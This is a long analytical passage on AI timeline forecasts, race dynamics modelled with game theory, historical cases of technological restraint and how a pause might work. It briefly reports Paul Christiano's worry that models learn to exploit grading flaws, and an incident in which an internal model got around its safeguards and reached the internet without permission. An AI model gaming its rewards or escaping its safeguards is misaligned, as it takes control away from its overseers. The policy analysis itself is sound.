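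AI has since passed the slow scenario in mathematics and software, four years early. It has solved many open problems in mathematics, and the best models have about an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a person a week. A panel member who cared more about robots might still choose the slow scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and calls all four plausible. In the one where progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours, and AI has already passed that level too.

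All three LEAP scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Slow progress would make business as usual more likely, but even in the rapid scenario, business as usual could continue for a while if companies and governments adopted AI slowly.

### Expected effects by 2040

Another LEAP question is closer to business as usual. It uses the writer Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", which ranks inventions by their effect on society, and asks where AI will be at the end of 2040. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

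| AI's effect by 2040 | Examples | Experts, mid-2025 | Experts, spring 2026 | Superforecasters, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | Credit cards, social media | 37% | 30% | 34% |
| Level 8 | Electricity, cars | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 or 10 | Industrial revolution, rise of humans | 32% | 35% | 32% |

Opinion moved slightly towards larger effects. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public hardly moved.

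Since the industrial revolution is at Level 9, the experts gave about a 35% chance that AI will be transformative by 2040. The other 65% includes Level 8, which is harder to classify. Electricity, a Level 8 technology, changed almost everything but took decades to do so, so Level 8 could still mean change at a familiar pace. If Level 8 doesn't count as business as usual, the experts' probability of business as usual in 2040 falls from 65% to 30%.

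Their forecasts for the next few years are closer to business as usual. The median expert in 2025 expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, as it seems to have done in 2024, total output per hour would be about 4.5% higher than without AI. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between 2025 and 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued.

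Murphy and colleagues found little evidence that the economists on their panel were more sceptical than the computer scientists, despite economists' reputation for scepticism. When they compared economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts with one another, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

### How wording changes the answers

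In the survey that Sarma and colleagues review, AI researchers expected labour to be fully automated 69 years after machines could outperform people at every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. Perhaps people think of something short and well defined when they read "task", and of a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation".

The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

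A median date can also hide the chance that something never happens. In spring 2026, the institute asked the panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. It set a high bar, with AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert's date was 2050, but only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall forecast:

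| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, so by these answers, AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050 or never.

In early September 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Metaculus uses its own definition of AGI. Its users choose which questions to answer, so people who find AGI interesting are probably overrepresented.

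The word "experts" is ambiguous too. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Some well-known forecasters do say this, but LEAP's median expert would find arrival that early surprising.

### What forecasters got wrong

Most of the errors in recent forecasts of AI's abilities were in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including his own. The table combines his results with LEAP's:

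| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
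| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The experts made the second forecast between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They expected the figure to roughly double by the end of the year, but it did so before the survey closed.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and their predictions for six months ahead tended to come true in six to 18 months. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. If that two-year forecast also took one to three times as long as predicted, it would come true between 2027 and 2031, but nobody knows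 whether the pattern in short forecasts holds for longer ones.

Most of these questions concern work a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest, so this conclusion calls for caution. A weaker reason for caution is that Todd has an interest in the conclusion, because he has argued since early 2025 that AGI may come by 2030. But the forecasts and outcomes are public, and some count against him, including his forecast that AI had only a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

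Predictions about the workplace did worse. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. It had settled five by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a small sample, and the site picks the most publicized claims, which are more likely to be wrong. The prediction about code was also wrong mainly about timing, since AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's new code by May 2026.

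In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, American unemployment was 4.0%, with no visible rise toward that range, though the period he gave runs until 2030. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

### How "AI 2027" has fared

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Even the most likely of many scenarios can be unlikely, so the story could fail to come true in 2027 without proving their forecast wrong.

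So far the story has held up well. Todd reports an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. At that speed, something the story places in December 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But revenue has grown faster than in the story, where the leading AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the story's writers, moving their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

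The largest change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the story. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

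The group's record makes this forecast worth attention, but the forecast is fragile. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. METR also said that a speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold wouldn't surprise it. If the true figure is 1.3, the new forecast loses much of its basis.

### Two individual judgements

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that AI training rewards high scores more than helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

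Most experts think disaster is much less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they see a 0.3% chance of an AI-linked catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, defining a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimate for 2030 rose only to 1% assuming rapid progress. An AI takeover might not kill that many people, so the experts and Christiano could both be right, but the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

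Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the review of explosive growth with Besiroglu, has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts his views with Lifland's. They disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about how fast the scores will rise, so another year of record scores wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Christiano and Erdil both know the field well, but each one's opinion should count for less than the forecasts of hundreds of people whose accuracy can be checked.

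### Business as usual in 2035 and 2050

None of these surveys includes a direct question about whether growth, work and institutions will still be changing at the pace of recent decades, but LEAP's answers allow a rough estimate. If there is a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, the chance by 2035 might be 20%, which leaves 80% for business as usual. For 2050, the panel's 40% chance of AGI, plus some chance that lesser AI transforms society anyway, leaves about 50% for business as usual.

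Someone who trusts the AI Futures Project might give business as usual 15% in 2035, mostly for the possibility that society adopts AI slowly or governments stop it, and 5% in 2050. These four numbers are judgements, but they make it easy to see how much depends on whom one trusts:

| Weight on LEAP's panel | Weight on the AI Futures Project | Business as usual in 2035 | Business as usual in 2050 |
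|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 64% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% | 28% |
| 25% | 75% | 31% | 16% |

Equal weights seem reasonable. The panel has underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, which is a reason to trust it less, but it has been right so far that the economic effects would be modest. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that superforecasters earned their reputations by predicting near-term events, and that their skill may not carry over to radically new events decades away.

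Asking more experts wouldn't narrow the range much. Disagreement between LEAP's experts accounts for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%. Even someone who knew which expert to believe would still face about half of the variation.

Business as usual also depends on what voters, companies and governments do, which forecasters have a poor record of predicting. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. The technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and later act as agents, but most of the predictions about politics and culture did not.

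## Whether competition makes advanced AI inevitable

One company or country probably can't stop advanced AI by giving up, because a rival would overtake it. Many people conclude that nobody can stop AI, but developers might stop if they could all do so together. Whether they would depends on how dangerous they think the race is and whether they can tell if their rivals have stopped. People have held back other technologies for decades, but none of those was likely to bring its owners as much money and power as AI.

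### Three claims about inevitability

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that somebody will eventually build it, that somebody will build it soon, or that nobody could have prevented it. Ege Erdil, for example, expects human-level AI to take several decades, but he co-wrote an essay arguing that AI will replace nearly all human labour whatever anyone does. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, compares this kind of forecast to a journey in which it may be hard to say where a traveller will be in an hour, but easy to say that she will have arrived in five hours.

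An event can also be certain even if people could prevent it. For example, a drug that every government could ban will still spread if none of them wants to ban it.

Even if somebody will eventually build advanced AI, a delay could leave time to make it safer. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people often treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

### The case for inevitability

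Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path, whatever people choose. *Are Technologies Inevitable?* tests this view with a thought experiment about how different technology would have been by 2022 if history had taken a different course soon after our species evolved.

According to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively stop. This implies that advanced AI, if it is possible, would eventually be developed even without competition. Neglecting a technology would only delay the capability, because people may reach it by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

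AI could follow this pattern. Suppose every government banned training runs above a certain size, and a model just over the limit cost $10 billion to train. If chips kept improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, an equally capable model would cost about $3,000 to train after ten years. With better chips alone, it would cost about $170 million, which many companies could afford. A lasting ban would have to cover more and more people, or also slow progress in chips and algorithms.

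But the conjecture gives no dates, and Bostrom points out that people may never use a capability they obtain. He also says it could be false if a technology is possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or if people never develop a technology they could, even though other research continues. A permanent halt to advanced AI would be an example of the second case. The conjecture therefore can't be used to prove that a halt would fail, because it assumes that such halts don't happen.

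If the conjecture is true, people will also obtain capabilities they would be safer without. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation, for example by giving a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first.

A stronger form of determinism comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently:

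- Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886.
- Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both built jet engines in the late 1930s.
- Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

Isolated societies also converged. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, currency, bureaucrats and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

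They accept that people can sometimes restrain a technology. They argue that nuclear energy was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price, but that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and smugglers took the designs of industrial machinery out of Britain in the early nineteenth century despite an export ban. In the 1990s, the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

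### Objections to determinism

Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor was essential. If Alexander Graham Bell had given up, we would still have had telephones, because Elisha Gray was working on one at the same time. Likewise, if one AI company closed today, its rivals would continue. But Bell and Gray were both free to invent the telephone, so their example isn't evidence of what happens when everyone who could build something agrees not to.

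Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out whatever people could have invented but didn't. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but as Grace points out, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Drago adds in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use wheels for transport. They had no animals suitable for pulling carts, but they could have used wheelbarrows.

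A determinist can reply that Mexico eventually got wheels. Drago objects that if determinism is compatible with any delay, no evidence could count against it. He makes a similar complaint about the rule that people always build technologies with an overwhelming advantage, because anything they don't build can be dismissed as not advantageous enough. The rule would be testable if we judged a technology's advantage before knowing whether people would build it. AI would then clearly count as having an overwhelming advantage, so a successful halt would refute the rule.

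Drago's best evidence is about timing. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, even though keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, funded by donors who didn't expect a return. If those people had chosen differently, today's AI might have come years later. This counts against the claim that AI had to arrive when it did, but not against the claim that somebody would eventually have built it.

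Both sides have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Mechanize ends its essay by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Drago co-founded the company Workshop Labs and wants talented people to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, argues that determinism overlooks the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Humanity isn't well coordinated now, but a civilisation that coordinated well could choose which technologies to develop. That improvement may not happen, or AI may arrive before much of it does.

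*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) places these arguments in a longer history. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams predicted that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vinge later gave competition as another reason to expect such acceleration. Fisher and Severini distinguish strong believers, who think AI is certain to transform society, from weak believers, who think it is likely to. They think the strong position requires something closer to faith than science.

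AI has advanced so much since Fisher and Severini wrote that expecting AGI now takes less faith. But their point about competition still matters. Those who believe AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to try to build it first. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

### The race as a two-player game

Game theory makes this argument precise. Imagine that two countries, A and B, each choose whether to stop developing advanced AI or continue. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A and then for B:

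| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by stopping. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even if A were certain that B would stop, A would still gain by continuing.

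Now suppose that racing alone is itself dangerous, because a country that wins may lose control of what it has built. The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the other numbers stay the same. If A thinks B will stop with probability q, then

value of stopping = 3q

value of continuing = 2q + (1 – q) = 1 + q

Stopping is better when 3q is greater than 1 + q, or when q is above one half. If each country is at least that confident that the other will stop, neither has a reason to continue. But if each expects the other to continue, each country's best choice is still to continue. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, and it can end with both countries stopping or both continuing.

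The more dangerous it is to race alone, the less trust the countries need:

| Value of racing alone | Stopping is better if the chance that the rival stops is above |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 25% |

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because the winner would face serious dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that deterrence could help by giving countries more time to find solutions together.

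The trust dilemma also explains how a belief in inevitability can become self-fulfilling without any change in the technology. If commentators persuade A that B will never stop, q falls below one half and A continues, which gives B a good reason to continue too.

An agreement to stop is harder to trust when there are more competitors. If the agreement fails when even one developer keeps racing, each developer has to believe that all the others will stop. With five developers who decide independently, each must be at least 84% confident in each of the other four for there to be an even chance that all four stop. With ten developers, the figure is 93%.

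### How much danger is enough

Grace builds a game in which the danger appears explicitly. Building AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, but if anyone builds, there may be a disaster in which both players lose ten. She uses a 50% chance of disaster, which makes it best to do whatever the other player does. Working out the same game for other probabilities gives three ranges:

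| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other player does |
| 45% to 90% | Do whatever the other player does |
| Above 90% | Don't build, whatever the other player does |

The 45% threshold in Grace's game assumes that a disaster is no worse for a player than losing to a rival. If a disaster were ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 8%. Two governments could therefore agree on the chance of disaster and still be playing different games, because one minds losing to its rival much more than the other does.

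The 90% wouldn't change, however, because once a rival is building AI, the chance of disaster in this game is the same whether or not a second player joins. Joining only affects what happens if everyone survives. Fear of disaster can therefore persuade countries to stop together long before it persuades one of them to stop alone.

This assumes that the second player's only options are to race or do nothing. In another of Grace's models, players can also work on safety, and half of the benefit goes to their rival. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts all its effort into racing, but the best response is still to work only on safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. The result depends on her assumptions, especially that the rival uses the safety research, but it shows that racing isn't always the best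 response to a rival who races.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, estimate how bad losing control would have to be before a country preferred to pause. They assume that a country which races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, and that pausing makes AI completely safe but slows development. For two equally capable countries, their formulas give these thresholds, as multiples of the benefit of winning safely:

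| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Safe loser gets 30% of the benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The countries are in a trust dilemma anywhere between the two figures in each row. Pausing becomes more attractive if the technology is uncertain, because cutting corners is less likely to change who wins, and if the benefits are shared, because a country has less to fear from losing.

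When countries are unequal, a leader that fears losing control could pause while a less fearful follower tries to overtake it. In the winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would pause even against a racing rival if losing control were about as bad as winning is good. The follower would keep racing unless losing control were about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good.

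Roussel and colleagues describe their model as one of a moratorium, but a country that pauses in it can still win. If both countries pause, one still ends up with superintelligence, only more safely. The results therefore support careful development more than an indefinite halt. Roussel and colleagues also think countries increasingly fear losing control, based on expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether any government fears losing control more than losing the race.

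In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026) makes the same argument without mathematics. He writes that finishing first has little benefit if the finish line is at the edge of a cliff, and that China has at least as much reason as the United States to want a pause. If Chinese leaders see the same danger, self-interest is reason enough for them to pause. If they don't, an American plea for restraint may look like an attempt to protect America's lead.

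### When developers can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition erodes safety in a race to build AI. Several teams differ in ability, and each chooses how much effort to spend on precautions, which slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes enmity, which is how much each team dislikes losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

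Their formulas give these chances of disaster when differences in ability matter about as much as skipping precautions:

| Teams | What teams know | Full enmity | Half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nobody's ability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Two | Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |
| Five | Nobody's ability, including their own | 80% | 60% |
| Five | Everyone's ability | 83% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' abilities. Teams that don't know any team's ability may skip some precautions, but a team that knows its rival is close behind skips nearly all of them. The model can't be used to judge whether AI is inevitable, because it assumes that every team competes and that one of them builds it.

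Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Once AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the companies always race. When it is high, the leader slows down to let safety catch up. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other.

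In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. The two models differ because teams in the older one choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. Information about a rival's progress is dangerous when a team can only go faster, but useful when companies can make their own restraint depend on what they see.

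But seeing each other isn't enough if companies care only about profit. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, but by only 5% if they kept pace with safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both would be better off going slowly only if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5% a year, or about 40% over ten years. Companies would tolerate so much risk because they count only their own lost profits. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would want to slow down at a much lower risk.

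The effect of competition therefore depends on how dangerous developers think advanced AI is. If they think the danger is small, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and will race unless somebody changes the rewards, for example by punishing those who continue. If they think it is large, they can stop together, but only if each has good evidence that the others have stopped. Inspections and other verification can provide that evidence but may be hard to arrange. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

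### Technologies that people held back

If competition always won, valuable technologies would spread wherever people could build them. Five cases test this:

| Technology | What people held back | For how long | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | The birth of cloned babies | Since the late 1990s | Small, since few people want it |
| Gene splicing | Experiments that might create dangerous organisms | About seven months, followed by strict rules | Small, since there were no products yet |
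| Nuclear power | New reactors in several rich countries | Decades | Large, in fuel costs and air pollution |
| Supersonic airliners | An American airliner, and civil supersonic flights over American land | More than 50 years | Modest, mainly slower travel |
| Biological weapons | Developing, making and storing them | Since 1975, with a massive breach | Almost none, since medical research could continue |

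Human cloning is the most complete success in holding back a technology. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, and no birth of a cloned person has been confirmed. Barnett and colleagues reply that this proves little, because a country would have to wait decades for any benefit. Their reply is strong because an AI company can profit from a better model within weeks. Grace points to genetic engineering of humans as a similar case, where countries held back without any explicit agreement even though it might have made them more competitive. A scientist in China did edit the genes of babies, and went to prison for it. A single violation could matter far more with AI, because a few edited babies don't threaten everyone else.

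The restraint on gene splicing was more like a pause. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and they mostly did. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which regulators relaxed over the following years as the dangers came to seem smaller. AI researchers also want to know whether an experiment is safe before they run it. But the biologists were a small group who mostly depended on public grants, and the first big biotechnology company, Genentech, wasn't founded until 1976. AI developers would have to stop while investors were spending close to $1 trillion a year.

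Countries will sometimes give up a lot for the sake of caution, as some did with nuclear power. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the mid-1990s. Fear of accidents was only one reason. Reactors also became very expensive to build, partly because of stricter safety rules. But France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and China is building many new reactors. Stopping AI would also mean giving up a lot, but it would depend more on what other countries do. Germany could close its reactors without needing France to do the same, whereas a country that fears superintelligence gains much less by stopping alone.

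Supersonic airliners were also part of an international race. Britain and France were developing Concorde, the Soviet Union had its own aircraft, and supporters of an American one warned that the country would fall behind. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft anyway in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. President Trump ordered them to lift the ban in June 2025. America lost very little by dropping out, since Concorde burned a great deal of fuel, found few buyers and stopped flying in 2003. Poor economics was much of the reason for the restraint, so the case is weak evidence about whether countries would hold back something as profitable as AI. It does show that people can greatly overestimate how much a country would lose by dropping out of a race.

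The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest parallel to an agreement restraining the AI race, because it required rival powers to give up something they could develop in secret. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty came into force in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

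In terms of the two-player game, America stopped while its rival continued. America still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the cheating harmed it far less than the game assumes. A country that gave up advanced AI while a rival secretly continued might have no such protection. The treaty still had some effect, since most countries never built biological weapons and those that do must hide them, but a rival's signature was weak evidence that it had stopped.

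None of these cases combines rivals, enormous profits and a lasting worldwide halt. Grace lists other examples of people sacrificing a lot for caution, including an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But that ban didn't require rival powers to trust each other. So history is better evidence that people can delay a valuable technology than that they can give one up for good.

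Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the real test, because they have no substitute. Competition produced these weapons but didn't spread them everywhere. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many others have the money and expertise to build them. Countries such as Germany and Japan chose alliances and inspections instead. This restraint limited the bomb's spread only after it had been built. It would be a hopeful precedent if the danger from AI came from many countries having it, but not if the first superintelligence could escape control.

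## What a deliberate pause or slowdown would require

Even if every AI developer were willing to stop, they would still have to agree on what counts as stopping, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. No such arrangement exists as of December 2026. Companies have delayed some models for weeks, and the American government has forced one company to withdraw two products, but no treaty limits how capable AI may become. Verification is the hardest part. Inspectors could probably find the largest training runs by tracking chips and electricity use, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous run needs.

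### Halt, pause, pacing and the option to pause

People who want to slow AI down may mean any of these:

| Proposal | What it would stop | What could continue | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | All training of more capable AI | Use of existing AI | When AI meets agreed conditions, if ever |
| Pause | The same, for a time | Use of existing AI | On a set date or after a set event |
| Pacing | Any step that gets too far ahead of safety work | Training, at a lower speed | Step by step, as safety work catches up |
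| Option to pause | Nothing yet | Everything | Not applicable |

Suppose AI would become dangerous in 24 months at its current speed. A six-month pause would postpone that to 30 months from now, and slowing to half speed would postpone it to 48. A halt would postpone it for as long as the halt lasted. An option to pause would delay nothing until somebody used it, but without one, a government that suddenly wanted to stop would have no way to check on its rivals.

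A pause can also delay AI progress by less time than it lasts. If companies paused large training runs but kept installing chips and improving algorithms, effective compute would still grow about 3.4-fold in six months at current rates. The first model trained afterward could be roughly as capable as it would have been without the pause. A six-month pause would have to cover chip installation and algorithm research as well as training to delay progress by the full six months.

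### What would start it and what would end it

A credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, as Anthropic wrote in June 2026. The trigger could be a date, an incident or a measured AI ability.

Incidents are easy to recognise, and one has already caused a delay. OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But a rule that requires a pause only after an incident is useless if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

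A trigger based on ability could act earlier if developers test often enough. If the length of the tasks AI can finish grows tenfold a year, it grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly tests and tenfold between yearly ones. Regulators who test once a year would have to set the threshold at a tenth of the level they fear.

The end condition determines whether a pause turns into a halt. A fixed date is clear but may arrive before anyone has solved the safety problem. A condition such as "when scientists agree that it is safe" avoids this, but people will dispute how many scientists must agree. In Anthropic's present delay, the company itself decides. It has postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its own progress.

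### What to limit

Computing power is the most popular thing to limit because officials can count it before a training run starts. However, two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability.

A limit on ability is closer to what people fear, but developers usually learn what a model can do only after training it. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has credited OpenAI with a new yardstick for capability called perplexity. Perplexity normally measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity limit wouldn't loosen as algorithms improved, because it applies to the trained model's performance. But a model can get better at hacking or research through reinforcement learning without predicting text any better, so a perplexity limit alone would leave large gains in ability unrestricted.

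On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They expect the limits to change over time. This approach has the advantage of making the purpose explicit, but enforcing it would require a scale that measures people and AI together, which is difficult because AI's abilities are uneven.

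Under Amodei's proposal from the same day, a company that has trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

A waiting period matters more as AI research gets faster. The table shows how many rounds of improvement would fit into a year if research stopped during the wait:

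| Time the rest of the round takes | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| No time at all | Unlimited | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 90-day wait would limit progress to about four rounds a year, however fast the AI worked. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait hardly slows the company at present, because its rounds take four months.

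The rule has two loopholes. Research doesn't stop during the wait, because the previous model can continue it. A company could also release a series of small upgrades, none of which is "significantly" more capable than the one before. Regulators could close the second loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait.

### How a fixed limit wears out

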